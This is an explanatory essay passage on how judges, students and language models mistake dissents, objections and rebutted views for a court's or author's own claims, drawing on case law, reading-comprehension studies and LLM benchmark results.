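Two of the five justices who supported Part II of *Casey* also wrote opinions dissenting in part, so a judge labeled as dissenting in part may still agree with the quoted sentence. A quote from the winning side can also state a position that the Court did not adopt. In *Frontiero*, eight justices agreed that a rule on military benefits was unconstitutional, but only four wanted courts to treat sex discrimination as strictly as race discrimination. When the winning judges disagree on the reasons, lower courts usually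 look for the narrowest ground on which those judges relied, a rule the Supreme Court gave in *Marks v. United States* (1977), so a concurrence by one or two judges can matter more than the plurality opinion.

A sentence in a majority opinion is not necessarily a holding. Scalia argued that a remark in an earlier majority opinion, read one way, was "the purest dictum", meaning that the Court had not needed it to decide the case.

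A program can do some of this counting. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used simple text matching to find which justices joined each opinion in 489 Supreme Court cases, and whether they joined in full or in part. They chose only cases with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent, so *Windsor*, which has three dissents, would not have qualified.

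### Labels in citations

American lawyers normally cite a majority opinion with no label and add one in brackets for anything else. There are examples of the main labels in the US District Court for the District of Utah's *Kitchen v. Herbert* (2013), in which Judge Robert Shelby struck down Utah's ban on same-sex marriage six months after *Windsor*:

| Label | Kind of opinion | Case cited |
|---|---|---|
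| "(Roberts, C.J., dissenting)" | Dissent by the Chief Justice | *Windsor* |
| "(Scalia, J., dissenting)" | Dissent by another justice ("J." stands for "Justice") | *Windsor* |
| "(Stevens, J., concurring)" | Concurrence | *Zablocki v. Redhail* |
| "(plurality op.)" | Plurality | *Frontiero* |

Readers take a citation without a label to mean the majority opinion, so a lawyer who forgets to label a dissent in effect tells the court that it is law. The label can also appear in the text before the quote. Shelby introduces his longest quote from Scalia's *Windsor* dissent with the words "In his dissenting opinion", and the citation gives only the page and notes some omissions. That is enough for a human reader, but a program that looked only for labels in brackets would credit the passage to the Supreme Court.

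### A brief that quoted a dissent without saying so

In August 2021 a New York appeal court criticised a defence lawyer for leaving out the label. Police in Syracuse had searched Anthony Fudge's car after an officer smelled PCP, an illegal drug, and found cocaine. Fudge's lawyer argued that the smell alone did not justify the search. The main obstacle was *People v. Darby*, a 2000 decision that upheld a search in very similar circumstances. In the brief, the lawyer argued that the *Darby* court had relied mostly on what the officers saw, which looked like drug dealing, and quoted page 115 of the published report in support.

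The quoted words, which appeared to support the lawyer's reading, came from the dissent. In *People v Fudge*, Justice NeMoyer (2021) pointed out that the majority had mentioned only the smell and the officers' experience with it. The majority summarizes its holding on page 114, so anyone with the volume open could have found the mistake by turning back a page. Searching the whole report for the exact words would not have revealed the mistake, because the report includes the dissent.

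The dissent would not have helped Fudge even if it had been law. According to NeMoyer, the dissenting judge thought only that the appeal court should have deferred to a trial judge who disbelieved the officers. Fudge's trial judge had believed them.

NeMoyer called the failure to disclose the dissent "worst of all" in a list of complaints about the brief. That November, Newman and Ahmuty (2021), in *Ethical Considerations on Appeal*, quoted the criticism when advising lawyers to label any passage from a dissent. But in *People v Fudge* (2022), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, withdrew its 2021 opinion on its own initiative and replaced it with a short order that upheld the search for the same reason and did not mention the lawyer's conduct. The court did not explain why it dropped the criticism, and it did not dispute in the new order that the quote came from the dissent.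 The advice to label dissents is still sound, but a lawyer who cites the 2021 opinion for it is citing a vacated opinion.

It is hard to say how common this is. Glenn (2019), in *Persuasion through Candor*, lists quoting dissents and concurrences "without notation" among the breaches that lawyers commit with "alarming frequency". She cites one case in support but gives no rate.

A quote labeled as a dissent still misleads if it distorts what the dissent said. *The Importance of Accurate Quotations* (Burke, 2003) describes a government lawyer who took 12 days to file a response that a court had ordered "forthwith". To defend the delay, she quoted a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas as saying that the Supreme Court had never defined the word. Thomas had written only that the Court had never defined it as used in one particular statute. Her edits to this quote and another hid a Supreme Court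 decision under which "forthwith" usually means within 24 hours. The trial court reprimanded her for altering the quotes, not for relying on a dissent, and an appeal court upheld the reprimand.

### When a dissent describes what the majority held

Dissenting judges also describe the majority's ruling, usually to attack it. Such a sentence states the dissenter's view of the court's decision. Even when it is correctly attributed to the dissent, it can mislead a reader who assumes the description is accurate.

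In his *Windsor* dissent, Scalia described the majority's reasoning in ways that its author, Justice Anthony Kennedy (2013), did not:

| Scalia's description | The majority opinion |
|---|---|
| The majority says that DOMA's supporters acted "with malice" | Attributes to the law a purpose and effect of disparaging and injuring same-sex couples, but "malice" is Scalia's word |
| The "real rationale" is that a desire to harm such couples motivated DOMA | Mentions such a desire, but also discusses the states' authority over marriage, and rests the holding on the Fifth Amendment's protection of liberty |
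| It is "inevitable" that the same conclusion will follow for state bans | Limits its holding to marriages that a state has already made lawful |

Each of these descriptions has some basis. Scalia took passages from the majority opinion and replaced references to DOMA with a state law, to show how little would have to change. Readers can check that argument for themselves. But it concerns what the majority's reasoning implies, and the majority expressly declined to extend its reasoning that far.

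Chief Justice John Roberts, who also dissented, described the ruling as much narrower. A teaching edition of the case from Syracuse University includes a question for students about which of the two had the better argument. Both had a reason to slant their descriptions, since a dissenter may overstate a ruling's reach to warn people about it, or understate it so that later courts won't extend the ruling.

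In *Kitchen v. Herbert*, Shelby used the two dissents for different purposes. He cited Roberts to show that state bans were not before the Supreme Court in *Windsor*. The dissent is good evidence of this because anyone can confirm the point from the majority opinion, and neither side disputed it. He then quoted Scalia's prediction about state bans and wrote that the court "agrees with Justice Scalia's interpretation of *Windsor*". Shelby did not treat the prediction as a holding. He wrote that *Windsor* "does not answer the question presented here", and he gave his own reasons for striking down Utah's ban, based largely on earlier decisions about the right to marry.

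Comparing Shelby's quotes with the dissent shows that two of his cuts matter. Where Scalia refers to the "real rationale of today's opinion", Shelby replaces a gibe about the majority's legalistic language with an ellipsis. The gibe showed that Scalia was inferring a motive he thought the majority had obscured, not summarising what it wrote.

The other cut is in a passage that Shelby introduced by saying that Scalia "even recommended how this court should interpret" *Windsor*. As quoted, Scalia does not disagree "that lower federal courts and state courts can distinguish today's case", meaning treat it as not settling the question of state bans. An ellipsis replaces the words crediting that view to Roberts, and the quote ends before Scalia urges those courts to distinguish the case. Shelby cited the passage only to show that *Windsor* had left an important question open, and the passage does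 support that. But a reader of Shelby's opinion could easily miss that Scalia's recommendation pointed towards leaving state bans alone.

The next day, the legal blog Dorf on Law noted the irony in *Maybe Justice Scalia Just Can't Stop Himself* (2013), writing that Scalia's "chickens came home to roost". Box Turtle Bulletin (2013) quoted another passage in which Shelby agreed with part of Scalia's dissent in *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case that struck down laws against gay sex. Scalia had argued there too that the majority's logic extended to marriage.

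A dissenter's description of a ruling is normally more credible when it hurts the dissenter's own side, since a judge has little reason to invent it. Scalia's account therefore has some weight, although he may have thought the warning was worth the harm to his side. It would have had more weight if the majority had accepted it or if the other dissenters had described the ruling in the same way.

Scalia's prediction proved correct. The federal appeal court for the region, the Tenth Circuit (2014), upheld Shelby's decision and stated its own holding in a sentence beginning "We hold". Fahey and Hamstra, in *Kitchen v. Herbert*, a case summary begun in 2013 and updated in 2015, record that one appeal judge dissented and that the Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2014. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). It relied mainly on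 the right to marry, not on a finding of a desire to harm, so the result is better evidence that Scalia could predict the Court's decisions than that he had described *Windsor* correctly. Anyone who wrote in 2013 that *Windsor* had held state bans unconstitutional would still have been wrong.

### A dissent that became law

A dissent has no legal force when it is written, but a later court can adopt its view. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. Justice John Marshall Harlan II dissented, arguing that the liberty the Constitution protects is "a rational continuum" that includes freedom from arbitrary restrictions as well as the rights the Constitution lists, such as free speech.

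The correct description of that passage depends on the date:

| From | Status of Harlan's view |
|---|---|
| 1961 | One justice's view on a question that the Court had not decided |
| 1992 | A view that five justices adopted by quoting it in Part II of *Casey* |
| 2022 | A view adopted in a decision that the Court has since overruled |

Because Shelby was writing in 2013, he could fairly present the passage as one the Supreme Court had recognised as authoritative. His citation still labels it a dissent, and adds that *Casey* quoted it, which is why it counted as law.

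In 2022 the Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Harlan's view may still have authority, because the majority in *Obergefell* also quoted his dissent. Besides reading the 1961 text and *Casey*, a checker needs to know the date for which the quote is supposed to state the law, and how courts had treated the passage by then.

### Language models and split decisions

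No published rate seems to exist for how often language models mistake a dissent for the court's opinion. Among the closest tests, *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) includes questions about who wrote the majority opinion in a named case, but a model can answer these from memory without reading either opinion.

Zheng and colleagues gave ten models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and, for each, a yes-or-no question that the Court and the dissent had answered in opposite ways. Without seeing the opinions or any other information, the models chose the Court's answer 91% of the time and the dissent's 9%. The 9% therefore doesn't measure how often models confuse a dissent with the Court's opinion. The models may also have remembered some of the outcomes, since all the cases were decided between 2005 and 2025.

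The researchers then gave the models a description of a judge's general approach to law, based on past opinions, and asked how that judge would answer. The models were right 83% of the time when the judge had sided with the Court, but only 41% when the judge had dissented. They tended to give the Court's answer, which is the opposite of the mistake in Fudge's brief. A model with the same tendency when reading a dissent might attribute the majority's view to the dissenter.

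Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, made it harder for models to rely on memory. They took 500 federal appeal cases that judges had decided two to one, changed the names, and had a model summarise each side's best arguments with equal strength. Three models then picked the winning side between 46% and 54% of the time, close to chance. These were older models, and the summaries deliberately hid how the court had ruled. Still, because the judges themselves had disagreed, a stronger model might also struggle to tell from the arguments alone which side had won. The heading above an opinion shows whether its side won, provided the program that selects passages for the model keeps the heading attached.

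## How often human readers mistake an objection for the author's claim

Judge Quinn's order credited the court in *Jones v. Goodman* with an argument it had rejected, even though he could have read the whole opinion. Psychologists have studied how well readers understand arguments they have in full, mostly by asking university students to pick out the main claim. Students often chose the wrong sentence, and sometimes that sentence stated an opposing view. How often they made that mistake is hard to say, but one experiment gives a rough upper limit for short, simple texts.

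### Finding the main claim in a real argument

Larson, Britt and Larson (2004) ran the study closest to this question. They asked students to identify the main claim and the reasons in several fairly long, realistic arguments. The students got only 30% of these parts right, according to *How to improve argumentation comprehension in university students* (von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues, 2018). *Measuring university students’ ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) describes the 30% as accuracy in finding claims, but the task covered reasons too, so the figure doesn't show how many students found the claim.

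Some students mistook an undisputed statement, such as one that only introduced the topic, for the main claim. Others chose a piece of evidence or a counterargument. According to von der Mühlen and colleagues, they chose a counterargument when it came first in the text. Most arguments open with the claim, so readers may expect the first debatable sentence to state the author's view. That expectation would mislead them in the German newspaper columns that open with a long objection.

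Neither later paper reports how many of the errors involved counterarguments. Students got 70% of the parts wrong, but that figure includes every kind of mistake, so the rate of mistaking an objection for the author's claim could be much lower.

Explicit markers of the claim and reasons, such as "therefore", "because" and "should", helped students at every level of reading skill. But these words don't always mark the author's own view, because an objection can contain them too, as in "Critics say that the city should repeal the tax because it hurts the poor."

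In a second experiment, Larson, Britt and Larson tested a ten-minute tutorial that defined the parts of an argument and gave students steps to follow, such as writing down the main claim. It helped students who read in order to understand the argument, but not those who read to rebut it.

One possible reason is that people preparing a rebuttal are busy thinking of their own arguments. Soares and Storm (2017) asked participants to study arguments on several issues, then think of new arguments on some of them. Participants later remembered fewer of the studied arguments on those issues. However, this happened whether the new arguments agreed or disagreed with the studied ones, and the experiment tested memory rather than comprehension, so this effect is at most part of the explanation.

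The tutorial came out of a larger project. IES's *Improving Students' Comprehension and Construction of Arguments*, a grant record from the US government's education research institute, lists 19 small experiments. The team used the results to write four paper tutorials and then three web lessons of about 20 to 35 minutes each.

### Later tests with shorter texts

Von der Mühlen and colleagues gave 53 psychology students in Germany a more structured task. The texts averaged 89 words and followed a model by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into parts with different functions. Students read each text whole, then saw it in pieces and matched each piece to a part, with definitions on the screen. The examples below come from an argument about eggs that the researchers use to explain the model:

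| Part | Example (paraphrased) | Students' accuracy before any training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | People should not eat eggs | 62% |
| Datum (the reason) | Eggs contain a lot of cholesterol | 62% |
| Warrant (why the reason matters) | A lot of cholesterol is unhealthy | 35% |
| Rebuttal | Eggs may not raise the risk of heart disease in everyone | 89% |

In Toulmin's model, a rebuttal is a counterargument or an exception to the author's claim, not the author's reply to an objection. The students correctly identified 89% of the rebuttals. If they gave each piece one label, they mistook at most 11% of the rebuttals for the claim.

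The figure for ordinary essays is probably higher, because these students had definitions to consult and the researchers had already divided the texts. The rebuttal about eggs is also mild, since it limits the claim without denying it. In both model arguments that the researchers used for training, the rebuttal came last, where readers are less likely to mistake it for the claim.

Students labelled 68% of the parts correctly in full arguments that opened with the claim, but only 52% in those that opened with a reason.

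The researchers then gave some of the students about an hour of training in argument structure, while the others practised speed-reading. Afterwards, the trained students identified 64% of warrants, compared with 41% in the other group, but they were no better at identifying claims or rebuttals. Four weeks later, this advantage had disappeared. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.8 on a six-point scale after training, and was still 3.7 four weeks later. Students who have had such a lesson may therefore trust their reading of an argument more than they should.

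Berkle and colleagues tested 323 students on 15 arguments, each consisting of five statements in random order. The students had to sort the statements into claim, support and rebuttal. On average, they earned about 26% of the available points overall and 51% on the easiest argument.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Students got two points for sorting all five statements correctly, one point for four and nothing for three or fewer. A student who swapped only the claim and the rebuttal would score zero, the same as one who got everything wrong, so the scores don't show how often students confused the two. The random order also removed a useful clue, since authors usually put the claim first or last.

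### Noticing an objection without being able to name it

Readers seem to notice when a sentence goes against the rest of a text. Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor (2013), in *Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics*, measured how long 150 students spent reading each sentence of texts about evolution and television violence. One text argues that television violence causes real violence, but includes a report by other researchers that television violence "had no effect upon children's behavior".

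The experiment worked like this:

1. Other students rated how strongly each sentence supported or refuted the proposition at issue, on scales from 1 to 9.
2. The 150 students read two texts of about 1,800 to 1,900 words, one sentence at a time.
3. The researchers calculated how much reading time changed with each rating, after allowing for such things as the length of the sentence and the number of new concepts in it.

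In the evolution texts, students spent about 0.4 seconds longer on a sentence for each extra point against the text's position, compared with 0.13 seconds for each point in its favour. In the television texts, the figures were about 0.19 seconds and almost zero. Students slowed down at opposing sentences in every text except the one arguing that television violence does not cause real violence.

Students could also tell which side a whole text was on. In a pilot study, 36 students read the texts without titles and rated each one from 1 (completely refutes the proposition) to 9 (completely supports it). The two supporting texts averaged 7.1 and 7.3, and the two opposing texts 3.0 and 2.2.

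But noticing an objection is easier than saying what it is. Wolfe and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which students read short one-sided texts and correctly identified the opposing theme for fewer than half of them.

### Remembering a claim and who made it

Even readers who understand a claim may not remember it accurately. In 2008 Britt, Kurby, Dandotkar and Wolfe had students read one-sentence arguments, each with a claim and a reason, and recall them immediately. Berkle and colleagues report that about 25% of the participants in one task could not recall the claim correctly. Readers remembered the topic better than the predicate, the part that shows what the claim's author thinks about it. Skilled readers remembered more overall but had the same difficulty. Wolfe and colleagues report that whether readers agreed with an argument made no overall difference to how well they remembered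 it.

The 25% includes minor errors, such as remembering "the city should tax sugar" as "the city is right to tax sugar", so it is not the rate at which readers reversed a claim. In an essay that answers an objection, though, both sides have the same topic and often differ only in the predicate. A reader who remembers that a column was about sugar taxes and the poor, but not what the columnist said about them, could easily attribute the objection to the columnist.

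Readers also have to remember whose view they read. In 13 experiments with 7,510 participants, Mirny and Spiller (2025, *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*) found that people remember the source of an opinion better than the source of a factual claim. They suggest this is because opinions reveal more about the people who hold them. If the same is true of opposing views, readers should more easily remember that critics said "The tax is a disgrace" than that critics said "The tax falls hardest on the poor".

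### Why refutation texts help readers learn

Stating a view to reject it can be a good way to teach. A refutation text describes a common misconception, says that it is wrong and gives the correct account. For example, it might say, "Many people think that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. This is wrong. The tilt of the earth's axis causes the seasons."

Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 294 results from 76 studies that compared refutation texts with other texts, partly because some researchers had questioned earlier, favourable reviews. They found a consistent advantage for refutation texts. None of the 26 factors they examined strengthened or weakened the effect.

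One theory of why these texts work is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Will, Masad and colleagues (2019) set out in *The effects of refutation texts on generating explanations*:

1. A misconception stays in memory, because people can't simply erase what they have learned.
2. Reading about the topic brings it to mind again.
3. The text presents the correct information while the misconception is still in mind, so the reader can see that they conflict.
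4. The reader connects the new information with what is already in memory.
5. The explanation strengthens the correct information, which then comes to mind more readily than the misconception.

Will and colleagues analysed the answers of 75 students who had read ten short texts, half of them refutation texts. Afterwards, the students explained why statements about each topic were true or false. They scored an average of 7.0 out of 10 for accuracy on topics with a refutation text and 3.1 on the others. As an effect size, that is

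d = (6.96 − 3.09) / 2.85 ≈ 1.36

where 2.85 is the typical spread of the scores. By the usual standards of psychology this is a very large effect, but the comparison was generous to refutation texts. Both kinds of text stated the correct information, but only the refutation texts explained it. Some or all of the advantage could therefore come from the explanation and not from stating the misconception first. Will and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the explanation ultimately determined whether readers revised their beliefs.

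In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* (2011), students who read a refutation text about energy learned more and drew more inferences than those who read a standard text, but they did not remember more of what the text said. So a reader could learn the correct view of energy and still be unable to say which views the author had stated, or which of those the author had rejected.

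### When readers forget the correction

One possible explanation for later mistakes is that people remember a refuted claim with a "false" tag attached, and can forget the tag but still remember the claim. Someone who read Darwin's chapter years ago might then remember that he called the evolution of the eye absurd, but forget that he answered the objection.

Researchers disagree about how strongly corrected claims continue to affect people's judgments. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, studied whether false information about a person still influences others' impressions of that person after a retraction, and found mixed evidence. Their question is slightly different from whether readers mistake an objection for the author's claim, because a reader can know that a claim is false and still wrongly remember that the author believed it.

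### Readers who see only a quote

The participants in these experiments had a complete text, or at least all the parts of an argument, so the error rates above don't directly apply to someone who sees only a quote, such as a human judge in a quote-verified debate.

Some of the findings probably apply to people reading quotes. Explicit markers helped readers of all abilities, but a short quote can omit these markers. Students mistook a counterargument for the author's claim when it came first, and someone who sees only a quote always reads the quoted view first.

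Other findings don't apply to isolated quotes, because they depend on the rest of the text. Readers slowed down at sentences that went against the author's position, but someone who doesn't know that position can't notice the conflict. Refutation texts work by presenting a misconception together with its correction. A quote that contains only the misconception lacks that benefit, and may teach the misconception to someone who had never heard it.

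The experiments apply more directly to the person who chooses the quote. She has the whole text, but she may mistake an opposing view for the main claim and copy it accurately. A lawyer or debater is probably also reading the text to rebut it, as the students were when the tutorial failed to help.

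## Whether language models can tell whose view a sentence states

Published tests give very different impressions of how well a language model could tell an objection from the author's own claim. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, answered about 98% of questions correctly on past law school entrance exams, which test how well people follow arguments. It scored only 25% on a test of identifying, from news sentences, what people other than the author believe. Strict marking in the news test explains part of the gap. Neither test used a text as long as Darwin's chapter or Turing's paper.

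### How FactBank records who believes what

The news test uses FactBank, a collection of 208 news reports. For each event in a report, annotators recorded whether it happened according to each person or group with a view on it. States also count as events, such as "hurts" in "The tax hurts the poor." *FactBank 1.0* (Sauri and Pustejovsky, 2009) reports a kappa of 0.81 for agreement between annotators, which is high for such detailed work.

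The instructions that Saurí (2008) wrote, in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, divide the work into three tasks:

1. Find the words that introduce someone's view, such as "say", "argue", "know" or "doubt".
2. Identify the source that each of these words introduces, which is usually its grammatical subject.
3. For each event, label how certain each source is that it happened. The author is always one of the sources.

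One of Saurí's examples is "Slobodan Milosevic's son said Tuesday that the former Yugoslav president had been murdered". It needs three labels:

| Event | Source | Does the event count as real for this source? |
|---|---|---|
| "said" | The author | True |
| "murdered" | The author | Unknown |
| "murdered" | The son, according to the author | True |

The author vouches that the son made the statement but takes no position on the murder, so the author's label for the murder is "unknown". Annotators have to go by the text, whether or not they believe the son themselves. The words "according to the author" are there because readers have only the author's word for what the son said. FactBank calls the son a nested source.

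An event inside k reports needs k + 1 labels, one for the author and one for each source. In "The minister said that critics deny that the tax hurts shops", the event "hurts" is inside two reports, so it gets three labels. It is false for the critics and unknown for both the minister and the author.

The holder of a view counts even when vague, if the wording implies that somebody has the view. For example, "Iraq is believed to have" a weapon introduces an unnamed source, presumably experts. "The move seemed aimed at" something does not introduce a source unless the sentence says to whom it seemed that way.

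FactBank's labels record whose view a sentence states in more detail than most schemes do, but the label "unknown" is a poor guide to whether the author endorses a claim. Suppose a columnist writes, "Critics say that the tax hurts the poor." FactBank labels her own view of "hurts" as "unknown", and a program that reads one sentence at a time would give the same label whether her next sentence was "They are right" or "They are wrong". Like the Penn Discourse Treebank, FactBank credits a statement to the author if nothing in it introduces anyone else, so it too would credit Turing with the words of his theological objector.

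Most similar collections record only the author's belief. One of them, CommitmentBank, concentrates on claims inside questions, negations, conditionals and phrases with words like "might" (Jhang, *Hearsay or Fact?*, 2026). In these contexts, a small change in wording can change what the author accepts. For example, "Do critics know that the tax works?" suggests that the speaker thinks it works, while "Do critics think that the tax works?" leaves that open.

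### Scores on FactBank

In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested seven models on 280 sentences from FactBank. They gave the models detailed instructions, including one to answer "unknown" when an author merely reports an event, but no fully labelled example sentences. In one version, the model found the events, identified the sources and chose the labels, all from a single prompt. In the other, a smaller program trained on FactBank found the events first, and the model did the rest.

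The second version gave better results for every model. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, and an answer counted only if the source, the event and the label were all correct:

| Model | Author's beliefs | Beliefs of other sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 |
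| Llama 3.3 | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

o1 scored higher on the author's beliefs than the best earlier system, which had been trained on FactBank and reached 76.6. Nobody had previously published a score for the other sources.

The poor results in the second column probably understate how well the models identify holders. Murzaku and Rambow sorted DeepSeek-R1's 326 errors on nested sources into four groups. The model chose the wrong source in 123 cases and missed an event in 77. In the other two groups, it wrongly treated a word as an event or labelled an event incorrectly. These groups contain 73 and 53 errors, but the paper's text and table differ on which is which. Depending on which is right, 40% or 46% of the errors were about what counts as an event, which hardly matters to someone checking a quote.

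Some sources were also marked wrong because of FactBank's naming conventions. FactBank names a source with a single word, so a company called Trurit Inc. becomes "Inc." Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the models' answers to this style, which raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 17.5 to 25.3. When they instead showed GPT-4o the correct source and asked whether the model's answer meant the same person or company, the score rose only to 27.1, so the style of the names can't be the main problem. In 13 other cases, FactBank's answer was the pronoun "it" and the model typically gave the company's name, which a person checking a quote would prefer.

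The kind of mistake that remains matters more, because a checker that attributes someone else's view to the author makes the same error as a reader misled by a quote. Murzaku and Rambow write that this was the most common mistake about sources. However, their table lists 50 cases as "Gold=AUTHOR", which would normally mean that the *correct* answer was the author and the model named someone else. The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

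Some of the labelling errors are debatable too. For "Mary said it will happen", FactBank labels Mary's view of the event "unknown", though many people would say that she is committed to it happening. The "unknown" label is clearly right for "Mary offered to buy an apple", where the models tended to label the purchase as something that happened or probably would.

No one seems to have published a rerun of this test with models from 2026. The scores come from models that are nearly two years old, and newer ones may do much better.

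### "Someone said that"

Jhang did test 2026 models, but on the narrower question of whether a model treats a reported claim differently from a plain one. The experiment used everyday situations. For example, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained. Then you learn that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby, which makes rain less likely.

Jhang tested 15 model set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on up to 240 situations. Each situation had one new fact that supported a conclusion and one that counted against it. The models estimated the probability of the conclusion before and after reading a new fact, which Jhang introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

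In every set-up, new information moved the estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was attributed to "someone". The other two showed no clear difference. So most of these models respond to an attribution cue, even a vague one.

It's hard to say whether models respond enough to the reported wording. Jhang had no human estimates to compare with, and a stranger's remark about a festival is decent evidence that there is one. In seven of the set-ups, the reported wording also made models more likely to move their estimates in the wrong direction, which a sensible discount wouldn't do. Jhang didn't ask the models who held the view, or test any case like that of an author who reports a claim in order to reject it.

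### Why a news article cites someone

Journalists often cite people because they want readers to believe what those people say. *FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labels 3,226 sentences from English-language news to show when this happens. The labels mark each factual claim, whether the sentence supports it by citing a source, and what kind of source it is, such as a witness, an official or an expert.

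Claims without a supporting source were nearly twice as common as claims with one. When journalists cited a source, they paraphrased it 66% of the time and quoted it directly 34%, so a program that looked only for quotation marks would miss about two-thirds of these attributions.

Quotation marks don't show that the writer relies on the speaker, either. In one example, a journalist reports that after a test flight Elon Musk said, "One day Starship will land on the rusty sands of Mars." Mor-Lan and colleagues didn't label this as citing a source for a fact, because the news is that Musk made the remark, and the journalist isn't using Musk's authority to show that the landing will happen.

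This distinction is close to endorsement, but the scheme has no label for the case that matters most here, a claim that the writer cites in order to dispute it. The annotators also worked with single sentences, so "Officials said that the bridge was safe" would presumably count as an appeal to officials even if the article went on to describe the bridge's collapse.

Mor-Lan and colleagues trained seven small models. The best scored an average F1 of 0.73 over all the labels, and 0.85 at finding claims supported by a source. The researchers didn't test any leading models.

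### Good debaters, poor annotators

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) found reasons to doubt that a model can follow an argument just because it can argue well. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models, on subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs.

The models were persuasive. When 15 people listened to audio versions of the debates, those who didn't know AI was involved said they had changed their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew or had been warned.

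Five professional annotators then read the transcripts and recorded, for each argument, things like whether the speaker gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether the speaker had answered any counterarguments. Four other models, including DeepSeek-R1, answered the same questions. The annotators agreed closely with one another (average kappa 0.86), but the best model's average agreement with them was about 0.3. On whether counterarguments had been answered, one small model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, did no better than chance.

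De Wynter and Yuan's experiment shows that a model's skill in debate is weak evidence that it can tell whether someone has answered an objection, an ability a checker needs. Their conclusion that the models don't understand the dialogue is stronger than the data support. The models tended to give the same label repeatedly, so some of the disagreement may come from how they used the rating scale. The models are also old now.

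A broader benchmark, *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), combines 46 tasks from earlier research on arguments, including judging whether one statement supports or attacks another. None of the tasks tests whether a model can tell if the author accepts a given statement.

### Exam questions about a statement's role

The closest existing test comes from admission exams for law and business schools. Some of their questions quote a statement from a short argument and ask what role it plays. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collects 6,138 questions from these exams for testing language models, and about 3% of its test set are role questions.

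In one of them, the author attacks the view that punishments should fit the seriousness of the offence but be harsher for repeat offenders. The author argues that this view makes the seriousness of an offence depend partly on considerations "as remote as what an offender did years ago". If those were relevant, almost everything else would be too, and nobody could work out how serious any offence was.

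In this question, students must identify the role of the statement about remote considerations. The right answer is "an allegedly untenable consequence of a view rejected in the argument's overall conclusion". In all three wrong answers, the statement is something the author accepts, such as the conclusion or a premise. A student who picks one of them has made the same mistake as someone who quotes the statement as the author's view.

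This question also tests something that FactBank would probably miss. The only cue is "It implies that", and "it" refers to a position rather than a person, so under FactBank's rules the author would probably be the only source.

The models of 2020 did badly on role questions when Yu and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer from the options alone. In a 2023 follow-up, *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, accuracy was again lower on role questions than on most other types, but the differences weren't significant.

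Models have since become far better at these exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT, which appeared after their training data ended. The five best scored between 96% and 100% on it, and between 97% and 99% on 1,037 questions from ten older exams.

Ku doesn't report role questions separately, but we can estimate a rough lower limit for GPT-5's accuracy on them. The older exams had 633 logical reasoning questions. If 3.2% of them were role questions, as in ReClor, there were about 20. GPT-5 got about 6 of the 633 wrong, so even if all 6 were role questions, it answered around 14 of the 20 correctly. The real figure is probably much higher. The models tested are from 2025, so current ones are presumably at least as good.

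The exam results are the best evidence that a strong model can recognise a rejected view in a short passage. They also make it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1's score of 25% on FactBank reflects a general inability to track who believes what. Models did slightly worse when they had to answer without reasoning first. For example, GPT-5's score on logical reasoning in the older exams fell from 99.1% to 95.3%. Turning reasoning off in a checker to save money would therefore be unwise.

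### Longer texts

An exam question makes the job easier in two ways. It lists possible roles, one of which is correct, so the model never has to come up with "a view the author rejects" by itself. The argument is also short. Passages in ReClor average about 74 words, so an objection and its answer can't be far apart. But the reading comprehension passages in Ku's exams run to several hundred words, and the five best models still got at least 96% of the older questions on them right, which is encouraging.

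Essays, papers and court opinions can put a view much further from the reply to it. In their introduction, Bezerra and Amancio raised the possibility that models were relying on memory, and they gave their verdict in the abstract and a later section. The California Court of Appeal put one of its reasons for rejecting an argument in a footnote. FactBank scores single sentences, so it can't show whether a model would find either reply, and neither can FactAppeal or Jhang's experiment.

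A better test would quote one sentence from each of a set of real essays and have the model say who holds the view and whether the author accepts it. If the author's reply came in the next sentence in some essays and pages later in others, the results would show how quickly accuracy falls with distance. The test should also include sentences the author accepts, because otherwise a model that called every view rejected would get a perfect score.

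Even a perfect result on whole texts wouldn't apply to models that see only a quote. A model that understands a text may still report it inaccurately. *Citing Less Critically* found that when models write citations, they turn criticism into endorsement far more often than the reverse.

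## Summaries that credit authors with views they rebut

A summary is usually harder for readers to check than a quote. They can search the source for a quote, but a summary rewords its source, so if it presents a rejected view as the author's own, there may be no sentence to look up. The best-known example is about a US president's religion.

### The overview that called Obama a Muslim

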